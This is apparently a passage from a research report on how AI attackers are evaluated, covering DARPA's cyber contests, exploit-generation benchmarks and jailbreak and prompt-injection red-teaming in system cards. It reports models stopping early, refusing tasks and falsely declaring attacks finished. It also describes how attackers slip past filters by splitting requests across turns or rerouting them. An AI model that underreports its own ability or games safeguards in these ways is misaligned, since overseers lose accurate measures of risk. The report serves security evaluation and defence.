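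Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted about nine and a quarter hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive, though some accounts give eleven. It was divided into 96 rounds, most with 15 programs in play. Each system ran its own copy of every program and could repair its own copies and attack those of its six rivals.

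Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. For each program in each round, a system earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a repaired program failed the organisers' tests or used much more time or memory than the original.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke the system's copy in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
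- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the system broke.

A system that kept its copy of a program running perfectly, defended it and broke every rival's copy earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 400 points. If the system broke only three rivals' copies and a rival broke the system's copy, it earned 100 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 150 points.

A central referee launched all the attacks and decided which had worked. A successful attack either crashed the program with particular values agreed beforehand or leaked four bytes of a secret that changed every time the program started. The referee's decisions were therefore nearly perfectly reliable, although one system sometimes guessed the secret at random and once got it right.

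The referee also made the results comparable. Every system faced the same programs at the same time, could attack each rival's copy at most ten times per round, and had to meet the same definition of success. The organisers controlled the sources of randomness so that rerunning a round would give the same scores. Comparisons of jailbreak methods often lack these conditions.

### Flaws that all seven systems missed

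Every program in the final had at least one known flaw, which its author had to prove with a working attack. Price and colleagues report that the seven systems broke only 20 of the 82 programs. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) gives the total as 87, but Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, also gives 82 in a message quoted by Stortz (2017).

So all seven systems failed to break 62 of the flawed programs, or 76%. Suppose a developer in 2016 thought a similar program had a 50% chance of containing such a flaw, and all seven systems then failed to break it under contest conditions. The developer's estimate should then fall only to 0.76/(0.76 + 1), or about 43%.

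The systems had done much better in the qualifier, where they found flaws in about 76% of the programs. But a simple crash counted as a success there, while the final required a controlled crash or a leaked secret. The final also allowed less time, and each program was in play for about 100 minutes on average. The systems may therefore have found flaws in the final that they could not turn into attacks in time.

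Patches probably explain few of the cases in which nobody broke a program. At least one finalist usually left a program unpatched until somebody broke it, so a working attack would normally have had an unpatched copy to succeed against.

The successful attacks were also similar. According to Eagle, most of the flaws were stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area. In his opinion, only one attack legitimately exploited the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. The programs managed this memory in ways the systems had never seen. In at least five programs, though, the systems found flaws that the programmers had not put there on purpose.

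A decoy gives more direct evidence that the attackers shared blind spots. One team added a decoy flaw to most of its repaired programs. The flaw looked easy to exploit in common analysis tools, but an attack could not reach it on the contest's machines. Several rival systems wasted attacks on it.

None of this measures how much the systems' findings overlapped. The organisers released records of which systems succeeded in each round, but both Eagle and Price et al. report only the combined total of 20.

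The programs were simpler than most real software. They ran on a purpose-built operating system that offered only a few basic operations, and many were so small that the organisers padded them with unnecessary data and calculations. *Rise of the HaCRS* attributes the poor results to the limits of the underlying techniques. If those techniques missed most flaws in these simpler programs, they would probably have missed at least as many in ordinary software.

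The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams for about 48 hours at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Mike Walker, who managed the machine contest, told DARPA (2016) that any finish except last place "would be shocking". Later accounts put Mayhem last. This suggests that a program could survive the best machines of 2016 and still be vulnerable to skilled people. The two contests used different programs, so the result doesn't show how many of the 62 surviving programs people would have broken.

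### Why an idle system would have come third

fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used the published score data to estimate what a system would have earned by doing nothing at all:

| System | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| An idle system (estimate) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
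| Crspy | 236,248 |

The estimate may be slightly high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked against an idle system's unrepaired ones. But *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's simulation that also put an idle system third.

Patching strategy explains much of this. Replacing a program took it offline for a round, during which the system scored nothing for it. Since the attackers broke only 20 programs, most repairs lost points without preventing an attack. One finalist replaced all but three of its programs, apparently whether or not anybody had broken them. Price and colleagues conclude that waiting for a successful attack before replacing a program would have earned more points.

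Even the winner, Mayhem, benefited from doing nothing. It took too long to receive data and stopped acting for roughly the last 30 rounds. By fuzyll's figures, it earned 80,467 points in those rounds, compared with an estimated 80,600 for an idle system.

In the final, a program's security score depended on whether a rival had broken it. In the qualifier, the organisers had also used their own attacks, and a system that returned the flawed programs unchanged scored zero. They dropped these attacks in the final because they expected repeated repairs to make them useless. As a result, a flawed program that no rival broke scored as well as a safe one. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the final rewarded low measured risk instead of low true risk. Final rank is therefore a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws.

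### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest used real open-source software written in C and Java, such as the network tool Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 flaws in it, most modelled on old ones. Each of the seven finalists had about 143 hours, $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

In the final, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally put the number of planted flaws at 70, so some earlier accounts report lower percentages. In the semifinal a year before, the systems had found 37% and repaired 25%. The increase does not reflect progress alone, because the two rounds used different programs and the organisers made some of the final's flaws easy to find in order to test repair.

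The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at first, and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later reported 25 in ten projects. After the contest, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, adapted the winning system to run outside the contest's cloud and found ten more bugs in eight projects.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be proving a flaw, repairing it, assessing a bug report or linking related findings. Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give total spending of $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price. Zhang and colleagues' tables imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates, so the official figure probably includes duplicates. One system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Without duplicates,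 the cost was about $830 per success, or about $4,500 per distinct flaw, including spending on repairs.

Repairs were harder to judge than crashes. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked them by hand after the contest. Zhang and colleagues tested two AI repair tools on the contest's flaws. Among the repairs that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 38% from one tool and 46% from the other were wrong. Some of these wrong repairs stopped the particular crash but left the underlying flaw in place.

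### Which component did the work

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the contest's programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The finalists found 22 of the remaining 29. Some of these required an input in a complicated file format, or one that would pass through an encoding step correctly, and random changes rarely produce such inputs. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of the 22.

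Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. One team used only parallel fuzzing and language models, and found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. But 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which the system could see a recent code change, which narrowed its search.

The teams' spending makes the results harder to interpret. The numbers of correct finds below are each team's counted submissions multiplied by its accuracy, and they include both real and planted flaws.

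| Team | Spent on language models | Spent on cloud computing | Correct finds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | 43 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | 28 | 219.4 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | 34 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | 28 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | 28 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | 41 | 105.0 |
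| Lacrosse | $600 | $7,100 | 1 | 9.6 |

Teams that spent more on language models generally scored higher but did not reliably find more flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It found only two fewer flaws than Team Atlanta, which spent about 27 times as much on language models. 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth largely because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its points for repairs.

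Reliability affected the ranking more than technique did. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one challenge produced about a terabyte of files and filled their disks. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered.

Chin and colleagues point out that the contest provided no way to attribute results to individual techniques. Team Atlanta's system, for example, had several bug-finding modules that shared inputs, and it used language models to help produce inputs for its fuzzers.

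The share of flaws credited to a component doesn't show how many the system would have missed without it. In *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a new version of the fourth-placed system found 36 of the contest's 40 planted flaws in C programs, and 21 of those were credited to its general fuzzer. The system still found 35 when the researchers removed that fuzzer, but only 19 when they removed the part guided by a language model. The fuzzer found the easier flaws quickly, but the other part could find nearly all of them too, given more time.

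### How far the attackers' finds overlapped

Seven attackers are much better than one only if they miss different flaws. If each independently misses half of the flaws, all seven together miss fewer than 1%, but if they all miss the same half, seven attackers find no more flaws than one.

The 2025 results allow a rough check of whether the teams' misses were independent. There were 88 known flaws, 63 planted and 25 real. Team Atlanta found 43 of them, so it missed 51%. Multiplying the seven teams' miss rates gives about 5%, so if the misses had been independent, about three of the planted flaws would have been missed by every team. The actual number was nine.

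This calculation assumes that each system found planted and real flaws at the same rate. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the 28 flaws its system found were real. The system therefore found 35% of the planted flaws but only 24% of the known real ones. If the other systems were also better at finding planted flaws, independent misses would have left fewer than three planted flaws unfound.

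The data support the idea that similar attackers share blind spots, although nine flaws are a small sample and the shared misses had several causes. Two planted flaws required calculations related to encryption, which the language models kept getting wrong. In one part of a PDF library, six planted flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and the first to trigger could hide others. No finalist repaired the first flaw during the search to reach the rest. Ordinary fuzzing could have found two of the nine missed flaws, and Zhang and colleagues mainly blame practical problems for misses of this kind. For example, some systems tested each crash only once and discarded a valid find because the program crashed only on the second run.

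A flaw that every attacker misses may still be findable. *FuzzingBrain V2* later found both of the encryption-related flaws. It used newer language models, and the researchers told it which fuzzing set-up and error checker suited each flaw, so its total of 36 is not directly comparable with Team Atlanta's 29 from the contest. But like most of the finalists, it broadly combined fuzzing with language models. A program that withstood all seven systems in August 2025 could therefore fail against an improved version of one of them less than a year later.

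Using several attackers was still worthwhile. Together the seven systems found 79 distinct flaws, nearly twice as many as the best system found alone.

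## Automated exploit generation from 2011 to 2026

The Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifier counted a crash as a success, but its final required a working exploit, which the systems achieved far less often. An exploit uses a flaw in a program to do something the attacker wants, such as running the attacker's own code with the program's permissions. Requiring one is a stricter test of an attacker's strength than requiring a crash, which shows only that the flaw exists. To exploit the flaw, the attacker must trigger it and then control what the program does next, usually despite defences designed to prevent this.

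Many flaws can't be exploited. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), an article from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a program that writes 12 bytes into a space meant for 11. The code is wrong, but compilers usually round the space up, so the extra byte does no damage. A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous. If an attacker fails to produce one, a stronger attacker may still succeed.

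### The first automatic tools

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, generated exploits for five Microsoft programs by comparing each program with its repaired version. Three years later, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, presented the first system that both found flaws and exploited them without human help. They defined an exploit as an input *ε* that meets two conditions:

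Π_bug(*ε*) ∧ Π_exploit(*ε*) = true

The first condition holds if the input makes the program do something unsafe, such as writing outside its allotted memory. The second holds if the input also makes the program run the attacker's code. The symbol ∧ means "and". The system follows one path through the program at a time and records the requirements an input must meet for the program to take that path. It then passes these requirements and the two conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. Any solution is a candidate exploit, which the system runs to check that it works.

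The system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unknown flaws. It needed the source code, and Avgerinos and colleagues did not try to bypass common defences such as randomised memory addresses.

The group's next tool, Mayhem, needed only the compiled program. It was an ancestor of the system that won the Cyber Grand Challenge. The researchers ran a very simple fuzzer for 13 minutes on 1,168 programs from the Debian operating system. It produced 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct flaws, and they found by hand that five of these were exploitable. Mayhem exploited four of the five, taking at most 28 seconds for each. It failed on the fifth because one unnecessary requirement overwhelmed the solver. When the researchers removed that requirement, Mayhem exploited the flaw in less than five seconds.

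A developer who relied on Mayhem would therefore have judged an exploitable flaw harmless because of a quirk in the tool. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes such tools as sound but incomplete, meaning that the exploits they produce are real but they don't find every possible exploit. A theorem of computer science implies that no tool can be both sound and complete for every program.

The early tools also handled a narrow range of flaws. In 2013 they mostly exploited buffer overflows (writes past the end of a storage area) in programs about the size of common Linux utilities. Web browsers were too large and complex for them. In *PhD Thesis*, Heelan describes a similar focus in work before 2016 and considers those designs unlikely to extend to more complex flaws or to programs with modern defences.

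### The same flaws attacked by successive models

Language models can attempt any kind of flaw, and researchers can compare successive generations using benchmarks with fixed tasks. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. An agent receives the program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 51%, Opus 4.6 on 67%, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on 83%.

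CVE-Bench is a set of 40 tasks that require exploits against web applications. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) cites a best score of 13% on CVE-Bench, but that result covers a single generation of models, so it shows no trend.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, start where CyberGym stops. They give an agent an input that already triggers a flaw, and two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent proves its success by retrieving a secret that only an exploit can reach, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. The researchers first switched the standard defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

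| Model | Exploits with defences off | Exploits with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose by about a quarter, while the number of ExploitGym successes rose tenfold. Scores near zero can multiply more than high scores, so the logit scale gives a fairer comparison. On that scale, the ExploitGym increase is still nearly three times as large as the CyberGym increase (2.5 against 0.9). Some of the ExploitGym increase may come from extra instructions that only Mythos Preview received.

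A test on the Firefox browser shows an even larger difference between the same two models. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that, over several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.

Newer models are not always stronger attackers. Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6, and according to the records it often stopped early because it judged a flaw unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Developers had switched off their usual safety filters for these tests. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. A test of the public version of GPT-5.5 would therefore have measured the filters rather than the model's ability to attack.

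Scores have kept rising. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* lists Mythos 5, released in June, at 78% on ExploitBench. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially beat Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### Whether success rises smoothly or jumps

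ExploitBench helps to explain the sudden increase because it records how far each attempt got. Lee and Brumley gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, along with the code that repaired each flaw. They left all the standard defences on, including a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attacker who has gained some control inside V8. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The table gives the number of flaws on which six of the models reached each stage at least once:

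| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exploit works only if every stage succeeds, so moderate improvements at each stage multiply. If an exploit has five stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each, it completes the exploit about 3% of the time. Raising each chance to 80% raises the overall rate to about 33%. A test that records only complete exploits would show a tenfold increase, although the attacker's success rate at each stage rose by a factor of only 1.6.

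In ExploitBench, the publicly available models gained control inside the sandbox in 54 cases, counting each flaw once per model, and got past it in two (4%). Mythos Preview got past it in 21 of 35 cases (60%). The sandbox therefore seems to be a real threshold, and multiplication alone can't explain the results. The public models didn't generally run out of time there, since many stopped with much of their allowance unused.

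*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a clearer case of gradual progress that looks like a jump. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. But Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, so the share of complete attacks went from 0% to 30%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts a month later. It also finished a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

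Progress can be slow on less demanding tasks. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) ran the same software with different models on a fixed set of JavaScript flaws. The software produced 212 exploits with GPT-4o from November 2024 and 254 with Qwen3-Max from September 2025, an increase of 20%.

Averages over many tests lie in between. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the model was also ahead at discovering flaws. AISI measures progress by the length of tasks models can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024,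 faster than its earlier estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they had started a new one.

A smooth average can hide a jump that matters to a particular developer. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge change in practical impact. If a browser's safety depends on its sandbox, the developer needs to know whether attackers can get past it, which an average over fifteen benchmarks doesn't show.

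### A clean result from the previous generation

Suppose a developer had used Opus 4.6 to decide which of the 898 ExploitGym flaws were dangerous. With the defences off, Opus 4.6 would have failed to exploit 883 of them, but Mythos Preview exploited at least 142 of those 883 within the same two-hour limit. With the defences on, the developer would have concluded that none of the flaws was exploitable, but Mythos Preview exploited 45.

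Giving the older model, Opus 4.6, more time would not have corrected this. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran both models for up to six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first half hour and almost none after that. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours, so the plateau for Opus 4.6 showed only that this attacker had reached its limit.

Testing with several older models would not have helped much either. In the standard ExploitBench set-up, none of the eight public models managed to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws, although at least 18 of the flaws allowed it. Eight clean results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because nearly all of these models stopped at or before the same barrier.

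Recording partial progress would have given some warning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that among the models tested, only those since Opus 4.6 had made any progress inside the V8 sandbox. A tester who counted only complete exploits would have recorded zero for both these models and their predecessors. Recording every stage would have shown that the newer models often reached the sandbox and had one barrier left before a working exploit, but not how long that barrier would hold.

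A clean result should therefore include the date and the attacker's name, and a developer has to repeat the test when a stronger attacker appears, which can happen quickly. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months. According to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic released its first public model of that class on 9 June, although with safeguards meant to block such attacks. Repeating the test is also expensive. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost about $204 each, or roughly $25,000 for three attempts at all 41 flaws.

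Benchmark results can also overstate the danger to a well-defended system. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### Why one run is not enough

An attacker can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next without any change to the target. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured this by running four models 100 times each against the same deliberately weak server, which hosted a flawed web shop, a login service with an easy password and a file store open to anyone. A run counted as a full attack if the model broke into all three.

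Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, completed the full attack in 85 of 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in 25. A single run against the server with the Qwen model would have had a 75% chance of failing. If runs are independent, a tester needs 11 runs with the Qwen model for a 95% chance of at least one success, but only two with Flash-Lite.

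The ranking is less reliable than the variation. An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and Claude completed all the others. Erdem had also left Claude on a more random output setting than the other models. An earlier draft had mistakenly counted the errors from Anthropic's overloaded server as safety refusals.

The order of the other three models still depended on the task. Flash-Lite broke into the web shop in 92 runs and the Qwen model in 44, but the Qwen model read stolen passwords in 60 runs and Flash-Lite in only two. The models also failed for different reasons. The Qwen model declared itself finished too early in 52 runs, while GPT-4o-mini used up its 25 steps in 23 runs. A general benchmark score would not have revealed either problem. The models were old or small and the server was easy to attack, so the percentages are weak evidence about stronger models or harder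 targets.

Strong attackers also get inconsistent results on hard targets. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 V8 flaws, typically succeeding in two of three attempts at each, so a single attempt at such a flaw would fail about a third of the time.

ExploitGym allowed one attempt per flaw in its main comparison, so its totals are probably too low, and chance may explain some of the differences between models. GPT-5.5 exploited 29 flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and weaker models exploited four that both missed. GPT-5.5 produced 22 Linux kernel exploits, compared with Mythos Preview's 12. Counting the longer runs as well, the models together exploited 239 of the flaws, about 50% more than the best model exploited in two hours. Some of the increase must come from the additional attempts and time.

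### Known flaws and training data

These benchmarks use published flaws. A model's training data may include a description of a flaw, its fix or even an exploit, which the model could then reproduce. Newer models usually have more recent training data, so part of the improvement between generations could come from training on more of the test material.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues reduced this problem by having the judge reject copies of known public exploits. Most of the flaws have no widely available complete exploit to copy. In one case, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw first reported after its training data ended, though only with several standard defences turned off. But models sometimes took control through a flaw other than the intended one, as GPT-5.5 did in 90 of its 210 captures of the secret. The researchers left these captures out of the main totals because the model may have remembered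 some of the flaws from older versions of the software.

Tests on more recent flaws address the memorization objection more directly. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money) that attackers had exploited after every tested model's training data ended. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation within eight attempts each. Twelve cases are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the result is hard to explain by memorization.

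A model cannot have memorised an exploit for a flaw that nobody had found. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it could exploit unknown flaws in both kinds of software. The oldest flaw that Anthropic describes had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to LeoDex's article, Mozilla credited the model with finding more than 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

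The discoveries show that the model can do more than recall known flaws, but they don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. A success rate can be calculated on benchmarks because they contain a known number of flaws, but those flaws are public, so a model may be recalling them. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) comes closer to real discovery by requiring agents to find, trigger and repair 920 real flaws without being pointed to them, though these are also past flaws.

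In some tests, it is realistic for the attacker to know about a flaw in advance. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real harm comes from published flaws on devices whose owners have not yet patched them. A patch also shows attackers where to look, as Brumley and colleagues demonstrated in 2008. A company with unpatched machines should therefore test them with an attacker that knows about the published flaws.

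## How developers, governments and public contests use AI attackers

A clean result means more if it comes with the attacker's name and budget. By that standard, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 does well on budgets and less well on names. Fable 5.1 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards. The main tests against attackers were these:

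| What the test looked for | Attacker | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks (Anthropic) | A language model without the usual training to refuse | 400 calls per session, eight runs | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Help with cyberattacks (Trajectory Labs) | People | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Help with cyberattacks (10a Labs) | People and automated prompts | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that could serve as a weapon |
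| Dangerous information in chat (Gray Swan) | A trained AI attacker | 200 questions | Useful answers to two |
| Prompt injection in coding (Gray Swan) | A newer version of that attacker | 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts succeeded |
| Unwanted behaviour of any kind (Anthropic) | Mythos 5 and a version of it without the usual training to refuse | About 4,100 investigations | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |

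Only the last row names the attacking model. Mythos 5 is the direct predecessor of the model it tested and scores lower on most benchmarks, so the attacker was slightly less capable than its target. Anthropic describes its own cyber attacker only as a "helpful-only language model", so outsiders can't tell how it compares with the target.

That attacker could see which requests the filters blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Code then checked whether the attacker had reached its goal inside a sealed test environment, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

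Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in these tests. It grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could get hold of them. A critical jailbreak would be bad on all four counts, so the finding doesn't rule out less severe ones. Anthropic also says it doesn't expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

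The clean result from Trajectory Labs also depends on what counts as a success. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows individually. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1. Giving the second model the same tasks alone would test this.

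*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a stricter rule that the testing company Scale AI uses. Its graders score a conversation as a whole, so a model fails if its answers together make a working attack tool, even if each answer looks harmless. Under that rule, some of the four cases might count against Fable 5.1, although at least one was spread over separate conversations.

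### A stronger attacker changed the ranking

A weak attacker understates the risk, but a developer might still hope that it puts models in the right order. Gray Swan's coding tests are evidence against this. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with the optional prompt-injection filters off and the models' reasoning switched on:

| Target | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
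| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the older attacker but the least robust against the newer one. A customer who chose it over Fable 5.1 based on the older attacker's results would have picked the model that did worse against the newer attacker.

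The table compares products, including their safety filters, more than the models alone. When a safety filter suspects a cyberattack, it passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack that the newer attacker made on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though it might not have resisted the others, because the filter chose which requests reached it. The results show that one safeguard can weaken another, which testers would miss if they attacked the model without its filters.

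Gray Swan also discovered that some runs in earlier system cards were labeled as not using extended reasoning when the models had used it, an error that even a very strong attacker would not have corrected.

### Public contests as a check

In public contests, people search for attacks that automated systems might not find. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's CAISI and several developers to turn contest entries into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many different models. With 15 attempts, the chance of a successful attack was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. It was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

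People wrote these attacks, but the benchmark replays them as a fixed list. Models that were targets in the contests usually do worse on it, because contestants wrote many of the attacks for those models. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures then measure how well attacks on other models transfer to the new one. The same people should succeed more often if they attack the new model directly.

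Opus 4.8's results show how large the difference between fixed and trained attacks can be. It stood in for Fable 5.1 in 1,653 runs of the contest benchmark and failed once. In the coding tests with Gray Swan's newer attacker, it failed on roughly nine in ten of the requests it received in Fable 5.1's place. The two tests used different scenarios, and Gray Swan had trained its attacker on those used in the coding tests. Even so, the first result alone gave little reason to expect the second.

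Updating the list also changes the result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on the contest benchmark. By September, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, the rate was 4.8%, although the set-up had also changed to include rerouting to older models. The article's headline refers to a different result, in which no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a different set of 110 scenarios, using attacks first developed against Opus 4.7. The attacks succeeded in seven scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with the strongest safeguards on.

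Jailbreaking has become harder for people too. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports chief executive Matt Fredrikson's account of the company's first public contest, in September 2024. He said contestants often jailbroke Chinese models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. In 2026, Trajectory Labs spent about three days' worth of hours on Fable 5.1 and found no jailbreak that worked across tasks. The goals, testers and safeguards differed, so these results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

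Jailbreaks may not become less dangerous as they take more effort, because jailbreaking a more capable model lets an attacker do more. Oathout and colleagues cite the UK institute's finding that models could complete 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

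Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The best contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking an agent takes much more technical knowledge. About 15,000 people still belong to the contest's online community, though Gray Swan has had to work to keep them interested. If the number of skilled people keeps falling while targets get harder, contests will become a weaker check on automated attackers as developers rely on those attackers more.

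Few of these results compare people with machines on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Red did better than contestants on recreated contest scenarios, partly because it had better access to the target. The security firm Dreadnode has built an agent that plans and runs attacks from a plain-language goal, but hasn't formally compared it with experts, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-created the agent, thinks skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, at deception that depends on context, and at attacking new kinds of system with few past attacks to learn from.

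### What OpenAI and Google report

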